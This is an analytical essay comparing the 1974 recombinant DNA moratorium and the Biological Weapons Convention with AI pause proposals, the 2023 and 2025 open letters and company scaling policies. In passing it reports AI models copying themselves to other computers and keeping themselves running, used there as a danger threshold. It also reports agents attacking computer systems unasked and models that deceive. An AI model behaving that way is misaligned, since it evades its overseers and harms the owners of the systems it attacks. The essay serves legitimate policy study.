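Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into the bacterium *E. coli*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that the course's organiser, Robert Pollack, objected at once because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might carry cancer genes into people. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the work. By the summer of 1973, other researchers had copied foreign genes in bacteria, several groups wanted to do the same, and scientists at a conference had asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger.

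Berg, David Baltimore, James Watson and eight others replied with a letter in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids (small pieces of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on) that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have.
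- **Type 2:** linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

Other work could continue, though the signatories urged colleagues to think carefully before putting any animal DNA into bacteria. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee on the hazards and called for an international meeting early the next year.

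The signatories called for a moratorium because of "potential rather than demonstrated risk", which is the "safety not proved" condition. The condition for ending it was much looser than proof of safety. Work could resume once scientists had "better evaluated" the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules spreading. Because little evidence was needed to start or end the moratorium, it was unlikely to become a permanent ban.

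Many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The halt was voluntary and had no inspectors, so the claim of full compliance can only mean that no breach came to light.

### From a halt to a set of rules

About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. The scientists had very little data. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that Watson, who had signed the letter, now saw no danger and heckled that "we can't even measure the fucking risks!" Most participants agreed that the work should resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore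 and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, staff access only, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
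| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making a microbe that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

Scientists were still not to copy DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copy toxin genes, or grow more than ten litres of bacteria that made potentially harmful products. Berg and colleagues described the risk levels as provisional and expected to move experiments between them as evidence came in.

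The plan depended heavily on bacteria that could not survive in the wild, because a spill of such a crippled strain was much less likely to matter. The NIH included this approach in the detailed guidelines it issued in July 1976, which set four grades of physical containment (P1 to P4) and three of biological containment (EK1 to EK3). EK2 required a strain so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required researchers to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

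Legislators proposed laws, but none passed. The NIH could enforce its guidelines anyway because it paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, estimated that the controversy took up a third to half of his working hours between 1976 and 1978, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The guidelines could be amended, and within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) counts hundreds of millions of experiments and no documented harm to public health.

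So the moratorium probably prevented no disaster. It may still have been a good decision by the expected-value test, because it delayed only a few kinds of experiment, for a year or two, when nobody could rule out an epidemic. The case is better evidence that scientists can halt research than that they know when a halt is needed.

### Why the biologists complied

The scientists who called for the halt were believable because they were giving up their own experiments. They also asked for very little, and they worked in a young field that depended on one main funder. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases resembling AI in which private actors restrained a risky technology with little help from government. Such efforts were more likely when the risk was salient, the field was small, the government seemed ready to step in,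 and gatekeepers and respected scientists supported them. The recombinant DNA case met all of these conditions. Cobb thinks participants at Asilomar accepted rules largely because they feared harsher ones from the federal government.

The usual claim that little money was at stake is true only of the first few months. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force. Berg found out shortly before the Asilomar meeting and was horrified, because the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich. He kept quiet, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), and the patent earned about $255 million. Herbert Boyer, another signatory of the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi describes a commercial race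 to clone genes in the years after Asilomar, in which a team at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new rules while working on insulin.

Berg himself doubts that the Asilomar method would work on today's disputes, partly because economic self-interest is so often involved. Cobb goes further and argues that technologies should be debated before they are commercialized, and that it is already too late to do much about AI. That seems too strong, since nuclear power was already a commercial product when safety fears slowed its growth in several countries. But slowing it took laws, regulators and years of public opposition, and a letter from eleven scientists would not have been enough.

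### A treaty without inspectors

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological warfare off the agenda. *Biological War* (Jacobsen, 2026) reports that Baltimore later admitted they had believed, "somewhat naively", in a treaty that everyone held to. Berg defended the decision in 2004 by saying that such dangers were still far in the future. But the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme in late 1971, and Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

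The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. They must also destroy any weapons they have and may not help anyone else get them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The convention has no end date, although a state can withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests.

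Britain's first draft included on-site inspections and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and thought them of limited military use, so it had less reason to insist on inspections. The ban is hard to check because it depends on what a laboratory is for, and a plant that grows microbes for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where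 Russia, like the Soviet Union before it, has a veto.

The Soviet programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The programme aimed to use the new genetics to make microbes that resisted antibiotics and evaded vaccines, though its stockpiles still held unmodified strains in 1990.

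Outsiders failed to expose the programme for many years. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The secret came out only in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet facility defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and agreed to open the military sites to visitors, but Russian negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

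Without inspections, a country that complied also could not prove it. After the United States ended its programme, American agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow that the programme was secretly continuing. They stopped the deception in mid-1971, but the convention gave neither government a way to show that the story was false. In *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that the deception may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that it did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

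### What the ban achieved

The United States ended its programme before the convention was agreed, so the convention did not cause that decision. It did turn one country's decision into a rule that nearly every state accepts. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists 189 member states and credits the treaty with a strong norm against these weapons. No government today openly claims to have them. Leitenberg also finds that virtually no weapons or expertise spread from the Soviet programme to other countries, though this was partly due to American and European funding for converting the civilian sites. Nobody can know how many programmes there would have been without a treaty.

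The Western response to the defection may be the most useful evidence for the AI debate. Britain and the United States learned that their main rival had been cheating since the treaty began, and they responded with diplomatic pressure rather than new biological weapons. Their halt survived, although the objection that someone else will build the technology anyway implies that such a discovery should have ended it.

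The halt survived because both countries gave up so little. They had nuclear weapons, so matching the Soviet programme would have added hardly anything to their security. In the game between two developers, this is a case where stopping is best whatever the other side does, here because the prize is small rather than because the shared danger is large. But prizes can grow, and a Hoover Institution paper on biosecurity warns that weapons able to target people by their DNA would undermine one of President Nixon's three reasons for ending the American programme.

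### Other technologies that people gave up

*Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) lists about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though many still need proper analysis. States dropped most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never carried out. For centuries nobody built mechanised sawmills in England, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The list also includes AI, because the US military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" in the early 1990s. Maas suspects that the true number of cases is higher, because abandoned ideas leave few records while failures of arms control are easy to remember.

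Katja Grace's list, in the AI Impacts essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, is narrower. It covers seemingly valuable technologies whose development appears to have slowed drastically because of concerns about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear energy, human cloning and the genetic modification of people. Countries barely pursue the last of these, even though they have no explicit agreement against it.

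An obvious objection to such lists is that they include many things few people wanted. Grace partly concedes this about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, adding that "maybe these just aren't useful". The objection also applies to several of Maas's examples. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol ones, but poor batteries explain it at least as well. A case counts against the claim that technology is unstoppable only if somebody had a strong reason to go ahead and held back because of the harm.

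AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects cases meant to pass this test. One is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which it values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. But the benefit would be spread over the whole world, so no company could collect much of it. Grace's example of vaccines against strep A bacteria is stronger. US regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A kills about 500,000 people a year and an effective vaccine would have found buyers. The ban is also a warning that excessive caution can do harm. The objection therefore holds for many entries, but not all.

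Even a perfect list would not show how often restraint succeeds, since it leaves out the technologies that people tried and failed to stop. Such a list is enough to refute the claim that nobody ever gives up a valuable technology, but not to estimate how likely a halt to AI is.

Grace also replies that if unaligned superintelligence would probably destroy the world, it is worthless to its makers, so they have no economic incentive to build it. This is correct for people who are sure of the danger, but developers who doubt it still have an incentive, and they can also earn money from each weaker model along the way.

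### What carries over to AI

| Feature | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Biological weapons, 1972 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A small research field | Many states, few with programmes | A few leading companies, with others following |
| Commercial value | Little until the late 1970s | None | Very large already |
| Visibility | High among colleagues | Low | High for data centres, low for the work done in them |
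| Military use | Left off the agenda | Limited for nuclear powers | Broad |
| Ease of copying | Easy for trained biologists | Needs skilled staff and secret plants | Easy once a model exists, expensive before |

Of the factors in the table, the small number of leading developers most favours a halt, because a government would have far fewer organisations to watch than the NIH did. But the NIH could threaten to cut off funding to the organisations it watched, and a company with private investors and paying customers has no such funder. Maas notes that several conditions that helped past restraint are weak or absent in AI, including a long period of development with nothing to sell, a single institution in charge of the technology, and public aversion to it.

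Military use is a greater obstacle to halting AI than it was to banning biological weapons in 1972. Governments could renounce biological weapons and keep everything else in their arsenals. AI is useful for intelligence, cyberattacks, logistics and many kinds of weapons, so a state that believed its rival was cheating would have a much stronger reason to restart development than Britain and the United States had in 1989.

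The Soviet breach, often cited as proof that an AI treaty would fail, shows what can happen to a treaty that has no inspections and defines violations by their purpose. An AI treaty could limit something physical, such as the number of advanced chips in one place, and large data centres are much harder to disguise than fermentation tanks. Inspectors might not be able to tell what the chips are doing, which is a separate technical problem. The end of the talks in 1996 also shows that a government can sign a promise of access and then refuse to honour it.

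The way Asilomar ended the 1974 halt would be the hardest part to reproduce for AI. Biologists could weaken their bacteria, test them on animals and relax the rules as the results came in, with little chance that any single test would cause a disaster. Campaigners who cite Asilomar to argue for an AI pause need a similarly safe way to test superintelligence and relax the rules gradually. Without one, an AI halt could begin as easily as the 1974 halt but have no comparable way to end.

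AI models are easy to copy, which is a reason to halt development early. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent an innovation much more easily than it can stop an existing one from spreading. A trained AI model is a computer file that anyone who obtains it can run on suitable hardware. A halt on training stronger models would therefore be easier to enforce than a recall of models that developers had already released.

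## The open letters of 2023 and 2025

The two best-known open letters about AI both came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) sought a pause in training the strongest models, and *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) sought a ban on superintelligence. The biologists who called for a halt in 1974 were giving up their own experiments, but most people who signed the AI letters had nothing comparable to give up. No leading company stopped work because of either letter.

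### What the two texts asked for

The 2023 letter is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. The letter allowed other AI research to continue and did not ask anyone to withdraw a product. The 2025 statement is a single sentence, with a short preamble explaining why the institute wrote it.

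| | 2023 letter | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Activity halted | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| Trigger | Already met: near-human abilities and a race between companies | None; the ban would apply at once |
| Release condition | At least six months, with shared safety protocols written meanwhile | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
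| Burden of proof | On developers | On developers, who must also win over the public |
| Who must act | Companies, or governments if companies fail | Not stated, though a prohibition implies governments |

The 2023 letter is ambiguous about when the pause should end. One passage sets a minimum of six months. Another says that nobody should develop powerful systems without good grounds for expecting the effects to be beneficial and the risks manageable, and that more powerful systems require more confidence. If only the six-month minimum applied, companies could have resumed training that autumn without showing that they met this standard, whereas under the second passage the pause would continue until they did.

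The standard of proof is also unclear. The protocols were supposed to make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is the standard for a criminal conviction. In a footnote, the institute defends the phrase by citing OECD principles under which AI must not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". That is a much weaker standard. Regulators accept that new cars meet it, for example, even though driving is not safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

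The prohibition in the 2025 statement would last longer than the 2023 pause but cover less. A company could obey it for years while training ever stronger models, because the institute did not specify where superintelligence begins. The preamble describes AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets the threshold at "most" cognitive tasks, which a system might reach years earlier. The 2023 letter at least specified which training runs to pause.

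### Who signed

The 2023 letter had more than 1,100 signatures when Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March, and 27,565 by 5 May. Signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. A few signatories could have stopped some AI work themselves. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, which made an image generator, and three others were research scientists at DeepMind. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Some early names were fake, which the institute blamed on the letter leaking before it had a way to check signatures.

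In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a different, one-sentence statement, which described reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). It did not include a request to stop AI development. Both men thus publicly acknowledged that AI might cause extinction without concluding that they should not build it.

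The 2025 list was much broader. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October, and the statement soon had more than 29,000 signatures, according to the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA. The signatories included:

- **Politics and the military:** Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.
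- **Religion:** the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI.
- **Public life:** the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the actor Stephen Fry, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the businessman Richard Branson.
- **Science:** Bengio and Russell again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, who was still at Google in March 2023 and had not signed the earlier letter.

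The list of signatories is good evidence that opposition to superintelligence is not confined to one political camp, but weaker evidence that they would support the same law. In the comments they gave Hardin, Moore called superintelligence immoral and unnecessary, while the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that groom children and sell advertisements. Russell wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Agreeing on one sentence is easier than agreeing on a bill, which would have to define superintelligence and specify who inspects the data centres.

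### Why six months?

The 2023 letter does not explain why the pause should last six months. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, gives part of the reason, which is that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That is a reason to keep the pause short, but it is unrelated to how long safety work takes. The institute conceded that the reforms it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause short enough to be tolerable to a company worried about its rivals was therefore too short for its stated purpose.

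The letter asks the companies and outside experts to use the pause to write safety protocols, and asks developers to work with policymakers on regulators, audits, liability for harm and the tracking of large computing clusters. In April, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) expanded this into a brief for governments. Some critics said that nobody had explained what the time was for, which is not quite fair given these proposals. The better criticism is that the list was far too long for six months and that nobody knew how to write its most important item, a protocol that makes a powerful model safe.

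The threshold was also hard to apply. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cites, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute replied that training computation is a good proxy for a model's power, so the pause could apply above some number of operations. This would have worked as a rough rule for six months, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, so outsiders would have had to guess the threshold. Over a longer period, better training methods would also let companies build stronger models without crossing it.

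### The demand to shut everything down

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little, though Nate Soares, later his co-author, did sign. In an essay in TIME on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky called the six-month moratorium better than nothing but said he expected that building a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would kill everyone. He wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, which would be about 60 times the length of the proposed pause.

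He proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the big clusters of AI chips and track every chip sold. They would also cap the computation allowed in any training run and lower the cap as training methods improved, which would address the weakness in the institute's threshold. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

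That passage drew most of the attention. Some critics took it as a call for violence, and others as a call for nuclear strikes. In notes added over the next two days, Yudkowsky replied that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force and that he preferred to be frank about it. He wrote that he had proposed conventional strikes, and had accepted the risk that the other country might retaliate with nuclear weapons. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he complained that opponents still invented quotations about bombing data centres. He distinguished force that people can foresee and avoid, like the penalty for not paying tax, from private violence. He also argued that private violence would not work, because if someone ruined one AI company, the others would buy its chips.

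Yudkowsky is right about the misquotation, and his distinction between state enforcement and private violence is sound. But the proposal goes beyond ordinary treaty enforcement, as he admitted, since most treaties bind only the countries that sign them. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as the precedent. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter, and historians still argue about whether it slowed Iraq's nuclear programme or drove it into secrecy.

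Whether a strike on a data centre could be worth the danger depends on how much risk the data centre adds. Suppose that bombing it carries a 10% chance of nuclear war, and that such a war would be a fifth as bad as extinction. The strike then has to lower the chance of extinction by more than two percentage points. Yudkowsky thinks that a sufficiently powerful AI built anywhere would kill everyone, so for him the strike easily meets that condition. Someone who expects the data centre to produce a slightly better chatbot should find the proposal appalling. Much of the disagreement over the airstrike was about the second premise of the conditional argument.

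### Would the hardware pile up?

A common technical objection to any pause is that it would create a hardware "overhang". AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes this with the example of a five-year ban on AI progress. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train models with far more computing power than before, and capabilities leap to where they would have been without the ban. Compared with steady progress, this leaves safety researchers less time with each new generation of models and society less time to adapt.

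How serious this objection is depends on how long the halt lasts. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an estimate that the computing power used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, computing power would have doubled only once during the pause proposed in 2023. Over five years it would double ten times, growing by a factor of about 1,000. That figure is too high, because much of the growth comes from companies buying more chips, and they would have less reason to buy chips they weren't allowed to use for training. The objection still applies more strongly to the open-ended ban proposed in 2025 than to the 2023 letter that first made it popular.

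AI Impacts looked for the same pattern in several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies and found one partial match. The land speed record barely rose from 1939 to 1963, while aircraft makers developed the jet engine, then rose very fast once someone put a jet engine in a car. AI Impacts suggests that such jumps are rare partly because governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and talented staff leave while it lasts, and makers of the key component lose customers. These points are plausible, but few of the technologies were stopped by law and then fully released, so the search provides little evidence about what would happen if one were. Temporary bans also tend to last, which makes a jump less likely but supports the fear that a pause would become permanent.

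Gan's model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. This period takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, both judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Danger comes both from each month that a capable model is in use and from each advance to a stronger one. If a company pauses for 12 months at the start, the chance of catastrophe falls by almost five percentage points even if its safety research achieves nothing, because the company later spends less time at each dangerous level. If the pause starts after about month 13, the risk rises instead, because a more dangerous model is already running during the pause.

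In Gan's model, a sudden jump can be safer, but only on the assumption that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. Gan notes that the result could reverse if speed itself adds danger. People who worry about overhang believe it does, and the model doesn't resolve that disagreement.

After a year's pause in Gan's scenario, the company has four times as much computing power, so it can follow its original schedule using an eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of half. A rule that holds it to that schedule would prevent a jump in capabilities when the pause ends. In the 2023 letter, the institute quotes with approval an early form of such a rule, OpenAI's suggestion that leading developers might agree to limit how fast the computing power behind new models grows. The 2025 statement has no terms for a gradual restart.

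Hardware that accumulates during a pause, known as overhang, can also make an agreement easier to break. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a mutual pause in which a lagging rival would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start, but less than six after two years of full compliance. Inspectors would therefore have to detect cheating sooner each year. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes the claim that overhang makes a pause harmful from the claim that it makes a pause less helpful than it looks. Most of the evidence here supports only the second, weaker claim.

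### Harms already happening

Other critics thought the 2023 letter focused on the wrong dangers. Its first footnote cites a well-known paper on the risks of large language models by Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) that the letter distracted from the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* made a similar case with examples. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. A pause on training new models would not have addressed those errors or helped artists whose work companies had already used without payment.

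The institute answered that people can be concerned about both present and future harms, and that it had supported European and American measures against present ones. That is a fair reply to the charge of indifference, but it doesn't address the point about remedies. A training pause leaves every existing product running, so it doesn't directly reduce current harms. The critics offered little evidence that the letter also drew attention away from those harms. Like the institute, Gebru and colleagues wanted the burden of proof to fall on companies, which would be responsible for making their systems safe, but they wanted this applied to products already on sale.

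AI Snake Oil also argued that containment suits AI badly, because the know-how was widespread and a model comparable to GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 laptop. This is true of models that already exist, and would be a strong objection to recalling them. But the letter concerned models stronger than GPT-4, which only a handful of companies could train. The description of loss of control as science fiction has held up less well. By September 2026, Dario Amodei was describing an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to.

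### A ban that might never end

The 2023 letter set an arbitrary deadline, and the 2025 statement sets none. Its ban is "not lifted before" scientists widely agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute defined neither condition. Wide agreement might mean a simple majority of AI researchers or near-unanimity among all scientists. The public might be that of the United States, where the institute's own poll found most people in favour of waiting, or of the whole world. Even if both conditions are met, the statement does not oblige a government to end the ban.

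Critics can therefore say that the statement amounts to "never". Russell replies that it simply requires adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers say it might cause extinction. In most countries it is illegal to sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, and nobody calls that a ban on medicine. But drug regulators publish what a trial must show, and companies know whom to ask for approval. The statement proposes a similar default prohibition without naming a regulator or specifying a trial.

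A consensus is at least easier to reach than a proof, and biologists reached one about recombinant DNA within a few years. But they could rely on experiments, while researchers barred from building superintelligence would have to reach agreement from theory and weaker systems. The vague threshold is also part of why both Bannon and Rice could sign the statement. A precise one would have made the proposal more workable, but fewer people would have signed it.

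### After the 2023 letter

No laboratory paused, and Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023) noted in November that there had still been no moratorium. By then Musk had announced his own AI company, xAI. Altman told an audience at MIT in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a six-month pause might have set the leading company back very little, yet it still did not happen. Two months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute could point to White House discussions, Senate hearings and calls for regulation.

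The 2023 letter's failure to bring about a pause is good evidence that an open letter cannot stop a race when the people running it have not signed, but poor evidence that nobody could, because no government ordered a halt. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority did get OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country, acting on privacy grounds and not because of the letter. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI made changes. Blocking a website in one country is much simpler than stopping training runs worldwide, but OpenAI responded to the regulator's order within days.

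The case that the time gained by a pause could be put to good use has since become stronger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, whose company makes the Claude models, wrote that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the day could barely act on their own or deceive anyone. He compared studying them for alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can investigate, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He has an obvious interest in concluding that his company was right to keep going. His argument also covers only technical research. Governments could have set up regulators and audits in 2023 whatever the models could do.

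In Gan's model, the effect of pausing or slowing development depends heavily on whether Amodei is right about today's research. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15% when the company spends its 12-month pause on safety work and then resumes at the original pace. If the research achieves nothing, a rule that slows development by reserving most computing power for customers and safety work raises the risk by about five percentage points. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it becomes productive only once models can deceive and attack, developers who wait until then have less time left to stop.

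## AI companies' promises to stop if their models prove dangerous

No leading AI company accepted the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in March 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, instead committed the company to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. Under these policies, a company keeps training until its own tests find a danger it cannot yet handle.

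### How a conditional promise works

The policies share a basic procedure:

1. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.
2. It tests its models for that capability during and after training.
3. It specifies the safeguards that a model with the capability would need.
4. If the capability arrives before the safeguards are ready, the company stops training or releasing the model until they are.

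In 2023 Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), much as the NIH had sorted recombinant DNA experiments into grades of containment. It placed its models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks did, or if it showed early signs that it could act on its own, for example by copying itself to other computers and keeping itself running. Anthropic would then need security good enough to stop criminals from stealing the model, and protections against misuse that expert testers could not defeat.

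A model might also become dangerous between two tests. Anthropic therefore committed to testing whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It also aimed for the tests to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose a model at 1 unit of effective compute falls just short of triggering the warning. The next test would come by 4 units, in time to warn the company before the model reached 6, the earliest point at which it should become dangerous.

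Anthropic used the procedure in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to its new model Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could help people make biological weapons, though it had not established this. Anthropic did not pause, because the safeguards were ready. A conditional promise can therefore be useful even if the company never stops, because the prospect of a delay gives staff a reason to finish the safeguards early.

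Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, named the general form of these promises in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay development or release if it needs time to prepare them. Karnofsky thought that people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous could still agree on such a rule. Someone who expects no danger for decades should find it easy to accept, because they wouldn't expect it to make the company stop before then. This is an advantage over the open letters, but it depends on everybody trusting the tests.

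The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published in October 2023, advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause if they lacked the right safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

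The Seoul text is formally a mutual promise to halt, and its signatories included the Chinese company Zhipu. However, each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody inspects the companies or penalises those that fail to keep to them. The signatories also promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI (2025) issued a progress report that month, while several others published nothing. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the elements that the policies shared.

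### How the companies loosened the duty to stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect in May 2025, still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their promises depend partly on what their rivals did.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and it must halt development until it has specified those safeguards. However, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger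 had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. When the company revised it in February 2025, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if every relevant developer adopted something similar. Whether Google DeepMind followed them might depend on whether other developers did. This reservation was less specific than OpenAI's, which listed steps OpenAI would take before lowering its standards.

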